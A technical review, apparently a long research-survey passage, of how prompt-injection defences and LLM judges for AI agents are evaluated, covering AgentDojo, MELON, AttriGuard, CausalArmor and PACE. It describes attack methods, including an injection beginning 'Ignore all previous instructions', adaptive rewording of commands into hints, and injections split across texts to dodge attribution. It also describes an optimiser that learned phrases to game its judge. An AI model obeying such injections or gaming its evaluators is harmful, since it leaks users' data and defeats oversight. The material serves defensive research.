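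As a measuring instrument the same judge is poor, because no one removes the false alarms before they enter the published rate. It reports that 33.6% of responses are unsafe where the human labels give 20.7%. Let $\theta$ be the true share of unsafe responses, $q_1$ the judge's recall and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of safe responses that it passes. The expected reported rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

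In the audit $q_1 = 175/177 = 0.989$ and $q_0 = 566/678 = 0.835$, so

$$p = 0.989 \times 0.207 + 0.165 \times 0.793 = 0.205 + 0.131 = 0.336$$

False alarms account for 13 percentage points of the 33.6%. With these error rates, the judge would flag 16.5% of responses even if none were unsafe. If 1% were unsafe, it would flag about 17%, and roughly one flag in 17 would be correct. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the warnings from even the strongest judge would be correct.

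Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to judges:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

To use it, an evaluator must estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration set, a sample with both human labels and judge verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that most evaluations publish the raw rate without a confidence interval.

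The correction doesn't work for a judge that rarely flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a judge, which checked an agent handling customers' transactions. If a judge catches a fifth of the defects and never raises a false alarm, a reported defect rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%. But when a judge reports no defects, as the one in the paper did on one set of conversations, the correction has nothing to scale up, and the true rate could be almost anything.

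Comparisons between two systems are no more reliable, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. In the audit, the judge raised false alarms on 16.5% of safe responses with memory and 4.5% of those without. It therefore overestimated how much memory increased the rate of unsafe responses, giving 20 percentage points when the human labels gave 11. Correcting both systems' results with a single set of error rates makes the comparison worse. For example, the judge flagged 13.3% of responses without memory as unsafe, and correcting that figure with the error rates for responses with memory gives an impossible rate of −3.9%.

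*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) estimates the error rates separately for each condition. The corrected figures are still uncertain. When the paper allowed for an error of five points in each condition's rate, only one of its three differences was sure to keep its sign.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues accept that their judge overcounts memory-induced violations; in the audit it found 161, compared with 81 in the human labels. They argue that the upward trend is still real because the judge's mistakes, such as inventing a leak, are unrelated to how much memory has accumulated. This is less certain than they suggest, because the false-alarm rate nearly quadrupled when responses drew on memory at all and might also rise as memory returns more material. Comparing false-alarm rates at short and long histories would settle the question.

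Their second experiment provides better evidence and needs no judge. They gave OpenClaw and a similar agent passwords made of unique strings, and a program searched the agents' output, files and tool calls for those strings. Exposure rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. This supports the general claim, though the agents leaked the passwords for a different reason, which was that they followed their own old notes without noticing the danger.

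### Lenient, rigid and misled judges

Al-Tawaha and colleagues' judge was too strict, but others are too lenient. In the study of voice agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 recorded far fewer safety events than the human raters, and GPT-5 tended to give credit for partial effort. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), programs caught 27 safety violations by matching tool-call arguments. A judge missed 12 of them, even though it had the full transcript and the programs' source code. With the server's logs as well, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

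A judge can identify a problem and still excuse it, and more evidence cannot correct this kind of error. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and nine of them mentioned that the agent had reported a value contradicting the patient's record. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that gave four out of five to a software library containing live passwords. The library also silently discarded every error, which the judge praised as defensive programming.

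Judges are too sensitive to a rubric's wording and not sensitive enough to its meaning. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions for rating chatbot answers, and the measured rate of harmful answers varied by up to 24.2 percentage points. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed what the rubric asked for without changing the conversation or answer, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% and 32.2% of verdicts flipped on two sets of health conversations. A small language model wrote the reversed rubrics and may have gotten some wrong, but such errors probably don't explain so large a shortfall.

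*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they were generally unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from their default assumptions. This is a serious weakness in a judge of agent security. For example, if Dana's company lets her share budgets with an outside accountant, a judge given that policy may still flag the email.

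The judge also reads whatever the agent read, including text that an attacker wrote to influence a language model. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) recommends presenting tool results to the judge as untrusted evidence, but marking text as untrusted lowers the risk no more reliably for a judge than for an agent. *Risky-Bench* (2026) warns the judge that certain official-looking notices in tool results are forged. Testers can give this warning because they planted the notices, but a company reviewing Dana's real mailbox would not know which messages to warn about.

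### Letting programs overrule judges

Wahi proposes demoting the judge "from oracle to advisor". The proposal is based on months of running systems in which one language model rewrites a prompt to raise a score that another model awards. Under Wahi's rule, the judge cannot overturn a program's rejection. For Dana's assistant, a run would pass only if the program found no forbidden recipient and the judge found nothing wrong with the message.

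A biased judge gives a wrong result even when used once, but the bias does more harm when an optimiser uses the judge repeatedly, because the optimiser learns to exploit it. Wahi's optimiser learned to put certain phrases into every explanation because they made the judge more likely to pass it. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding faults in contracts.

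Four rounds of changes to the judge's rubric for code quality produced no gain. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. That difference is five of 54 code directories, and a model had written the reference scores for 39 of the 54. The result is therefore weak evidence for Wahi's broader view that constraints work better than advice.

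Evidence closer to agent security also favours combining rule-based checkers with model judges. In Ghafouri's study, a rule-based checker caught 71% of the inserted errors and a majority of the judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, because they missed different errors. The checker found every skipped laboratory test but none of the wrong medical codes, while the judges' majority found all the wrong codes but only 35% of the misreported values. These results don't show how often the checker raises false alarms, because Ghafouri included a run in the correct set only if the checker had passed it.

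Letting either the rules or the judge veto an action can only reduce misses and add false alarms. *AgentTrust* (2026) measured this tradeoff for a system that screens tool calls. Adding a judge to the system's rules cut missed risks from 6.4% to 0.3% and raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8%. In a pilot that consulted the judge only when the rules were inconclusive, the system kept about 80% of the improvement with about 30% of the extra false alarms.

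Some benchmarks average the two instead. For part of its tasks, *KnowU-Bench* (2026) computes

$$S = \lambda S_{rule} + (1 - \lambda) S_{llm}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the program's score. That is reasonable for grading how well an assistant meets someone's preferences. For a security violation it would let a courteous, well-written email earn half marks despite going to the wrong person.

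However, a veto makes the program's mistakes final, and programs make many mistakes. Dong and colleagues found checks that rejected correct work, and some of the worst failures Wahi reported began in ordinary code. One program reversed the labels on some contract clauses, and the optimiser then deleted correct tax rules to match the reversed labels. Another program replaced unreadable scores with a default of three out of five, and so promoted a prompt whose rubric had disappeared. *AgentTrustCI* sensibly suggests that when the judge disagrees with a program's rejection, the rejection should stand but someone should investigate.

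Deciding whether the program or the judge has the final say doesn't help when the program gives no verdict. A rule can confirm that Dana's summary went to her manager, but the verdict on Tom's sick leave still depends on the judge alone, and Wahi lists judges' poor sense of which faults are serious as an open problem. Wang and Gao suggest using a cheap judge to pick out such runs for closer review. This would be affordable, since JEV costs about $0.0002 per verdict and GLM about $0.015, but the reviewers would never see the unsafe runs that the first judge passed. On MCPHunt, JEV passed 31% of the unsafe runs for which it gave a verdict.

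Wahi's design also still has the problem it was meant to contain, because the optimiser may revise a rejected change up to three times using the judge's objections. A change accepted on the last attempt may be better, or it may only suit the judge better. Running the full test suite afterwards catches some of the changes that only suit the judge. Over about 50 rounds, automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had made the system worse after the judge approved them, and one of the six cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

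## Tracing an action to the input that caused it

Suppose Dana's assistant forwards the project budget to an outside address. A state check can confirm that the file left the mailbox, and an LLM judge can classify this as a breach. Establishing that it was an injection also requires finding out which text made the assistant send the file and who wrote that text. Siu and colleagues assign these questions to separate oracles, instruction attribution and source attribution.

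The first question is causal. The model had read Dana's request, five emails and perhaps a saved note. Blaming the stranger's email means claiming that the assistant would have acted differently without it, and a log of the run isn't enough to establish that. The second question is about record-keeping. The mail server records which account delivered each message, and the program around the model can store that information with the text. These records become less useful once the model merges several texts into a new one.

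### Is an input an instruction if it caused the action?

Siu and colleagues define an instruction as any input that caused the agent's action. They acknowledge that applying this definition requires solving causal attribution first, and that the definition gives a yes-or-no answer even though influence comes in degrees.

The definition works fairly well for the recipe. The line about baking at 350°F causes the oven setting, so it counts as an instruction, though a legitimate one if the user chose to follow the recipe. Finding the cause of an action therefore doesn't show whether the action was authorised.

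A delivery address is a harder case. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send a parcel to a new colleague, whose address is in an email. The address contains no instruction, but it is a cause of the order because the assistant could not place the order without it. Attributing the order to Dana's request and only the destination to the address would not distinguish this case from an attack, because an attacker who plants a false address also changes only where the parcel goes.

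Now suppose two emails each ask for the budget, and either would be enough to make the assistant send it. A common test removes one input $X$ from the context $C$ and measures how far the probability of the action $Y$ falls:

$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

Suppose the assistant sends the budget with probability 0.90 when it reads either or both of the emails, and 0.01 when it reads neither. Each email then scores zero, because removing it alone leaves the probability unchanged. Removing both gives a score of $\log(0.90/0.01) \approx 4.5$. Testing every combination of inputs would reveal this joint effect, but 20 inputs have more than a million combinations.

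Influence can also be partial. If an email saying that a client is waiting raises the chance of a reply from 60% to 80%, there may be no fact about whether it caused a particular reply. A detector therefore needs a threshold for how much influence counts as causing an action.

### Influence scores

A language model's attention weights set how strongly each earlier token affects the next one. Siu and colleagues consider attention and related measures only rough guides to which instruction caused an action, and users of commercial models usually cannot see the attention weights. To trace an action, *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) scores whole inputs and then single sentences. Its case study traced a leak of address data to an injected sentence that began "Ignore all previous instructions". This is only one attack, and its wording is blatant, so it is weak evidence about subtler attacks.

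*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar et al., 2026) uses the removal test above. When an agent proposes a sensitive action, a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, estimates how much the user's request and each piece of outside text contributed to that choice. If any outside text scores higher than the request, another model removes the instructions from that text and the agent chooses again. In a simulated shop, this cut the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and runs without an attack took 1.38 times as long.

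The attacker in that test could read the conversation and tailor injections to it, but did not know the defence. An attacker who also knew the defence would be harder to withstand. Kim and colleagues warn that attackers might spread an injection over several texts to lower each text's score, or practise against the smaller model if they learn which one it is.

The source of a detail can distort an attribution score even when there is no attacker. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the CausalArmor score from its published description in *Influence Is Not Authority* and tested it on 24 cases, such as a transfer to Alice. In one version the user supplied Alice's account number, and in another the agent looked it up with a legitimate tool. The transfer was identical and equally authorised in both, but the lookup moved the score towards "attack" in all 24 cases, with either of two scoring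 models.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the scorer, looking up the number lowered the score by 1.18 on average, where lower means more suspicious. Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory instead, lowered it by a further 0.53. The score therefore fell more because of where a harmless value came from than because of an attack. A threshold strict enough to avoid every false alarm caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

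These cases isolate one weakness and do not show how often it matters. A false alarm in CausalArmor may do little harm, because it leads to cleaning the text, which should leave an account number intact. It would do more harm in a system that blocked the call.

### Running the agent again

Another approach is to run the agent a second time with something changed. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, hide the user's request and ask whether outside text is enough to produce the action:

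1. The agent proposes its next tool call as usual, but the program does not run it yet.
2. A second copy of the model receives all the tool results so far. In place of the user's request, it gets a neutral prompt to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. The program stores every tool call the second copy proposes, since the two runs may reach the injected task at different times.
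4. If the original call closely resembles a stored one, the program stops the agent.

MELON would catch the case where either of two emails is enough to cause the action, because the second copy reads both. It would also allow the parcel order, because an address contains no instruction to order anything. But if Dana asked the agent to delete file 13 and a document happened to contain the same instruction, both copies would propose the deletion and MELON would block a legitimate action.

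On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24% but used about twice as many model calls. When there was no attack, the share of user tasks the agent completed fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. All nine false alarms involved users who had asked the agent to follow outside instructions, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues count these as real security risks. That is reasonable if a stranger can edit the list, but the assistant would seem broken to a user who had asked for a recipe.

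MELON compares only tool calls, so it can miss attacks that reach their goal through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. Such attacks made up 73% of the 66 that MELON missed across three models.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request and weakens the outside text instead. A model rewrites "You should send the report" as "The text states that the report should be sent", and turns structured data into plain sentences. The agent then chooses a tool call again from the same history. If it makes an identical call, the original may run. If only the arguments differ, an LLM judge decides. If the agent doesn't use that tool at all, the program blocks the original call.

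He and colleagues compared the two methods on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Measure | No defence | MELON | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | 57.6% | 54.4% | 67.4% |
| Attack success rate, fixed attacks | 16.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attack success rate, adaptive attacker | – | 82.0% | 6.6% |
| Average time per run under attack | 11.5 s | 16.6 s | 32.4 s |

The adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. MELON's near-perfect result on fixed attacks poorly predicted its performance against an attacker who knew how it worked. Its results also vary between models. On Llama 3.3 70B, fixed attacks succeeded 10.5% of the time, compared with 15.5% without a defence.

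AttriGuard's figures leave out the recipe problem, because its evaluation excludes tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine the action. It also excludes attacks that produce only text. The adaptive attacks that succeeded all aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker replaced the command with a hint that more information was available there. Because the hint wasn't phrased as a command, weakening commands had no effect on it, and the agent followed it as a sensible step in its task.

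Ahad and colleagues found a related weakness when the unauthorised action used the same tool as the authorised one. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Unauthorised calls matched the second run exactly more often than authorised calls did, and so skipped the judge more often. AttriGuard did better in complete runs of 14 ordinary tasks, where it reduced unauthorised outcomes under conflicting instructions from 24.3% to 2.9%. The version they tested also had a fault that could switch off checking for the step after a blocked call, and 18 of 168 sensitive calls ran unchecked.

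*AgentSentry* (2026) combines the two ideas in four replays, with the user's request kept or masked and the tool result kept or cleaned. More replays can distinguish between more explanations, but each requires another model run, and none shows whether the user had delegated the decision.

### Asking a model for the cause

Prompting a language model to identify the cause of an action takes less compute. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) screens each tool call with rules and then with a judge model. If the judge's verdict is uncertain, a further prompt has the model assess whether the user's intent or an injection probably caused the call. The judge's input includes the agent's reasoning and a tag on each text giving its source.

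Lin and colleagues describe this as an approximation to counterfactual analysis, since it doesn't remove any input or rerun the agent. The judge's answer about the cause can be wrong in the same ways as any other LLM judge's answer. Their complete system, which also filters inputs, restricts tools and undoes changes, lowered the attack success rate by about 42% on average. That figure doesn't separately measure how accurately the judge identifies causes.

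The agent could also name the instruction it followed. Siu et al. consider this promising if something other than the agent verifies the answer, because a model may invent a reason after the fact. He et al. reject the agent's own explanation as evidence, since an agent under an attacker's influence can justify the attacker's action.

An agent's stated reasons can also cause its later actions. Once an agent has written that it must forward the budget to finish its task, that sentence stays in the context and may lead it to try again after a filter has removed the injection. Kim and colleagues tested this by cleaning the outside text but leaving the agent's earlier reasoning in place. Attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time on average, compared with 0.29% when they also deleted the reasoning.

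### Labels that record where text came from

Source attribution looks easier, because a program can attach a provenance label to each text as it arrives. The difficulty is what to do when the model writes something new. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the only safe assumption at present is that the output $y$ depends on every input, so it takes all their labels:

$$\lambda(y) = \lambda(x_1) \cup \lambda(x_2) \cup \dots \cup \lambda(x_n)$$

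An action must also carry the labels of any data that determined whether it happened. If Dana says "book the room if the supplier has confirmed", the booking contains none of the supplier's words, but it depends on the supplier's email. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls this implicit propagation. *SPA* (2026) handles it by giving every step inside such a condition the label of the data the condition checks.

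In Dana's first run, the labels would spread like this:

1. The search returns the stranger's email with four others, and an "untrusted" label enters the model's context.
2. The model writes the summary. The program cannot tell which emails the model used, so the summary becomes untrusted, even if it ignores the stranger completely.
3. The message to the manager contains the summary and inherits the label.
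4. The model saves a note that the manager likes short summaries. It wrote the note from the same context, so the note is untrusted too.
5. The next session starts with that note in its context. Everything the assistant writes is now untrusted before it has opened a single email.

A rule that keeps untrusted text out of outgoing mail would then stop the assistant from sending anything. *AgentKernel* (2026) reports the same effect when a whole session shares one label, because a single web excerpt makes most of the session's memory inaccessible. Labels for secrets also spread. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, when an agent receives secret data from a tool, the agent and every command it starts later carry the label for the rest of the session. The agent's connections to approved addresses then need extra review.

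AgentKernel addresses this by labeling each memory item separately, but an attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between items and so gets too weak a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes labels that record how much each input contributed. This would shrink the labels, but someone would have to measure those contributions, which raises the causal question again.

A model can help trace an action to the input that caused it, though an injection may influence its answer. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives this task to a separate model that sees only the protected records and the proposed output. *SafeFlow* (2026) is stricter. It allows a model's explanation to count as evidence but never to remove a label.

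### What a review before deployment cannot license

Developers cannot always avoid tracing causes during a run by reviewing beforehand everything the agent will use. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mail skill, which consists of code that sends an email and a written description that tells the model what to put in it. The description can specify a harmless fixed template or tell the model to copy a password from its context. The code is identical in both cases, so developers cannot tell the harmless skill from the malicious one by inspecting the code.

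The theorem generalises the example. Suppose a review gives a safe skill and a leaking one the same verdict, and an attacker can trigger the leak. A gate that relies on that verdict must treat both skills alike, so it can't remove the runtime check for the safe skill without also removing it for the leaking one. A sound gate therefore has to keep both checks.

The obstacle is missing evidence, as with Dana's refund. The theorem does not apply to a review that can distinguish the two skills, for example by reading the description and noticing the password. But the attacker wrote the description, and may find wording that changes what the model does without changing what the reviewer extracts from the description.

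Li and colleagues therefore check each call just before it runs, when the actual arguments are known. Their system, PACE, works in four phases. It first freezes the proposed call, matches its arguments against a record of earlier values, and lists the call's effects. Next it looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect, and separately checks whether the user's request authorises the effects. It then runs, changes or blocks the call. Finally, it records the outcome for later checks.

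An experiment on 1,167 cases with Qwen 3.8 27B separated the contributions of the two checks. AgentDyn is a second agent benchmark.

| Checks in use | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Paths only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Authority only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
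| Complete system | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The path check alone stopped the attacks, but it also blocked most of the legitimate work. On AgentDyn it found a path to cut in 5,842 of 6,647 calls (88%), which shows how far the labels over-spread. The authority check blocked nearly as many attacks and let far more work through. On these benchmarks, it was more useful to know what the user had authorised than what had influenced the call.

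If the path check blocks a call but the authority check approves it, the complete system restores the call so that the agent can finish tasks it would otherwise fail. On the full benchmarks, the system completed at most three percentage points fewer legitimate tasks than an unprotected agent. However, restoring a call also restores its path from untrusted data. Li and colleagues prove that these paths stay cut, but their proof covers only a stricter version of the system, which they did not test.

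Both versions can also miss a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces, because PACE searches for registered secrets only in their original form and in a fixed set of encodings.

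## What an attack success rate measures

MELON stopped almost every fixed attack on AgentDojo but failed against most adaptive ones. Both results are valid, because an attack success rate measures how often a particular set of attacks worked on a particular set of tasks. It therefore depends on the testers' choices as well as on the agent. Many of the defences described so far have been scored on AgentDojo, so it is a good example of how such a rate is produced.

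### How AgentDojo calculates its rates

The first version of *AgentDojo* contains 97 user tasks, such as counting today's appointments, and 27 injection tasks (the attacker's goals), such as sending a security code to an outside address. The tasks belong to four simulated settings, or suites. Every pairing of a user task with an injection task from the same suite is one security case.

| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
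|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (chat, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| All | 97 | 27 | 629 |

An attack in AgentDojo is a template that turns any of these goals into a piece of text. The benchmark inserts the text into emails, files or web pages that the agent is expected to read while working on the user's task. Two state checks then score the run, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's goal.

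Let $U$ be the set of user tasks and $P$ the set of pairs. Write $done(u) = 1$ if the agent completes task $u$ when there is no attack, $done(u, i) = 1$ if it completes $u$ without harmful side effects when injection $i$ is present, and $hit(u, i) = 1$ if it achieves the attacker's goal. All three are 0 otherwise. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{utility} &= \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} done(u)\\
\text{utility under attack} &= \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(u,i) \in P} done(u, i)\\
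\text{attack success rate} &= \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(u,i) \in P} hit(u, i)
\end{aligned}
$$

Utility under attack and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. Claude 3 Opus completed the user's task in 52.5% of attacked cases and the attacker's goal in 11.3%, so in the remaining 36% it did neither. The attack success rate means little without the two utility figures, because an agent that stopped working whenever it opened an email would have a rate of zero but be useless.

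### Results in 2024 and since

The main attack in the 2024 tests posed as an important message from the user. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases overall, but the rate varied widely. It was 92% in the Slack suite and zero for one travel goal, which required two unrelated harmful actions.

The injection detector that lowered utility from 69.0% to 41.5% stopped the agent whenever it flagged a tool result. It cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but it also cut utility under attack from 50.0% to 21.1%. A simpler defence, in which the model chose the tools it needed before it read any outside text, cut the attack success rate to 7.5% and raised utility under attack to 56.3%.

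The tool filter did well partly because many user tasks in AgentDojo only require the agent to read something, while the attacks require it to send or change something. In 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so the filter could not help. It would not help with Dana's request either, because the assistant needs the mail tool to send her summary.

AgentDojo has grown since then. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports 949 pairs, which matches the original three smaller suites plus the 560 Workspace pairs in version 1.2.1. Workspace has therefore gone from 38% of the pairs to 59%. If attacks on an agent succeeded 10% of the time in Workspace and 50% elsewhere, the overall attack success rate would fall from about 35% to 26% between versions, even though the agent was the same.

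The attack that worked well on GPT-4o does little against some newer models. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) ran it on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed, using every suite except Workspace, and it succeeded about once in 389 cases (0.3%). Any defence added to that model would also show an attack success rate close to zero against this attack, even if the defence had no effect.

Many newer models have probably trained on this widely used template, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). If so, the low rate shows that the models recognise this one attack, but it is weaker evidence of how they handle other attacks.

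Attacks that people devise for a particular test still work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, helped analyse a public contest in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, at least one attack succeeded against every model, though some models resisted far better than others. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so one success proves that a weakness exists but gives little indication of how easy it is to find.

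### Four explanations for a low rate

For an injection to succeed, the agent has to read it, try to obey it and manage to finish the job:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reads}) \times P(\text{tries} \mid \text{reads}) \times P(\text{finishes} \mid \text{tries})$$

The attack success rate is low if any one factor is low. The agent may have refused, as the developer hopes, but it may also have lacked the skill to finish the attacker's task, never read the injected text, or faced a weak attack.

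**Lack of skill.** In WASP, Evtimov and colleagues tested agents on working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and Reddit. Across 84 cases, they measured how often an agent started on the attacker's task, as judged by an LLM, and how often it finished, as checked by a program. The table gives results for four of the agents.

| Agent | Started the attacker's task | Finished it | Completed the user's task |
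|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to rank instructions by source | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, with a warning in its system prompt | 16.7% | 0.0% | 86.9% |

The last two agents have the same attack success rate, but attackers diverted one of them three times as often as the other. Evtimov and colleagues use the term "security through incompetence" for cases where an agent is diverted but fails to finish the attacker's task. Their agents completed only 2% to 21% of ordinary tasks on the same two sites, so their failures at the attacker's tasks are not surprising. The o1 agent did best on the ordinary tasks and also finished the attacker's task most often. These agents date from early 2025 or before, and the protection shrinks as agents improve.

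Similarly, in AgentDojo's 2024 results, attacks on Command R+ succeeded in under 1% of cases, but the model completed only about a quarter of user tasks even without an attack. Claude 3 Opus's result is better evidence of resistance, because the model completed two thirds of user tasks and attacks on it succeeded in 11.3% of cases.

An attack can fail because the agent never reads the injection. One user task in WASP asks the agent to comment on a reported software problem and say that someone is working on it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that the agent can do this without reading the description that contains the injection. The paper replaces the task with one in which the right comment depends on whether the description mentions critical data loss. AgentDojo reduces the problem by placing injections in tool results that a reference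 solution reads, but an agent that approaches the task differently can still leave those results unread.

A low attack success rate can result from a weak attack. AgentDojo tested four attack templates on GPT-4o. The "important message" template succeeded 47.7% of the time, while the other three succeeded between 3.7% and 5.7% of the time. A tester who used only one of the weaker templates would have reported that GPT-4o resisted about 95% of attacks. Choosing the best of the four templates for each case raised the success rate about ten percentage points above that of the important message. Small changes in wording also mattered, and addressing GPT-4o as Claude roughly halved the success rate.

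Testers can check for each of these explanations. They can read the log to see whether the injected text reached the model. They can run the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request to see whether the agent has the skill to carry it out, and count attempts, as WASP does, to find agents that tried and failed. A weak attack is harder to rule out, because testers can only show that an attack is strong by finding one that works.

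### Why fixed attacks overstate security

Developers can train a model or filter on the wording of a published attack, either deliberately or because the text has spread through training data. The attack success rate then falls even if the agent is no better at telling who has authority. A real attacker will try another wording when one fails.

In January 2025, CAISI measured the difference on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the more resistant models. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that experts from the US and UK institutes developed new attacks using some of the Workspace user tasks and tested them on the others. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three suites, so they did not depend on details of the tasks used to develop them.

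Defences have the same problem as models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive testing to overcome twelve published defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two meanings of "adaptive" in this literature. It can describe an attacker who knows how the defence works and designs an attack around it, or one who sends attempts, observes the results and revises, perhaps without knowing what the defence is. Real attackers may do both, but a test that covers only one kind can miss attacks that the other would find.

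AutoDojo automates the second kind. A language model proposes six successive injections for each target and receives only the number of cases in which each one succeeded. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on the three AgentDojo suites.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier screens tool results | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier screens tool results | 7.2% | 15.4% |
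| DataFilter | A language model removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Rules drawn from the request limit actions, and a model checks for conflicts | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard had the best score of the four under the fixed attack and the second worst under AutoDojo. The two classifiers also reduced utility by a quarter to a half on every model tested, because they removed text that the agent needed. The defences that track where data came from resisted attacks better. One of these, CaMeL, gave the strongest protection overall but reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

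An attacker could succeed more often than AutoDojo's figures show. Ma and colleagues require each new injection to differ from the known ones it started from, and against some weak defences the new injections worked less well than the old fixed attack. An attacker could use whichever worked better. Ma and colleagues also allow only six rounds, and an attacker who used more might do better still.

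### Requests that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the user had left to outside content:

- **Fully specified:** the request gives the action and every detail, such as changing an address to one that the user types out.
- **Parameter-open:** the request names the action but not all the details, such as paying a bill whose amount and payee are in a file.
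- **Action-open:** the request leaves the action itself to outside content, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address.

Without a defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. PIGuard blocked the fixed attack in all three groups, but under AutoDojo the success rate was 54.2% for action-open tasks and 17.3% for fully specified ones. If a user tells the agent to follow a list, an attacker can write the injection as another entry, and a filter that searches for commands then has little to detect.

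The same difficulty applies to Dana's request to work through her notes. A single attack success rate averages her risky and safe requests together, so it may not describe either. If she mostly delegates whole lists, her risk is probably higher than the average.

The difference between the groups is large, but the estimates are rough. Ma and colleagues assigned the categories by hand, and the published action-open rates are all consistent with a group of just 24 cases, in which a single case would shift the rate by about four percentage points.

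Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which restrict what the agent may do, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% in every group. On many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT do this by allowing only tools that read data. This stops the attacker from changing anything, but it can also stop the agent from doing the tasks on the user's list.

### Tasks and goals missing from the test

A defence that blocks useful work gets a good overall score if the benchmark contains little of the work it blocks. Li, Wen and colleagues built AgentDyn because they think AgentDojo and similar benchmarks have this flaw. They make three criticisms:

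- **Few tasks require the agent to change its plan.** By their count, this is true of only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. A defence can fix the plan in advance and lose little utility.
- **Outside content rarely contains helpful instructions.** A real checkout page may tell the agent to log in first. If the benchmark has almost no such text, a defence can ignore every outside instruction at little cost.
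- **The tasks are too simple.** An average AgentDojo task takes 3.5 steps in 1.4 applications.

AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 560 security cases involving shopping, software projects and daily life. Its tasks average 7.1 steps in 3.2 applications, and every one of them requires replanning and includes a helpful instruction from outside. These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Utility without attack | Attack success rate |
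|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

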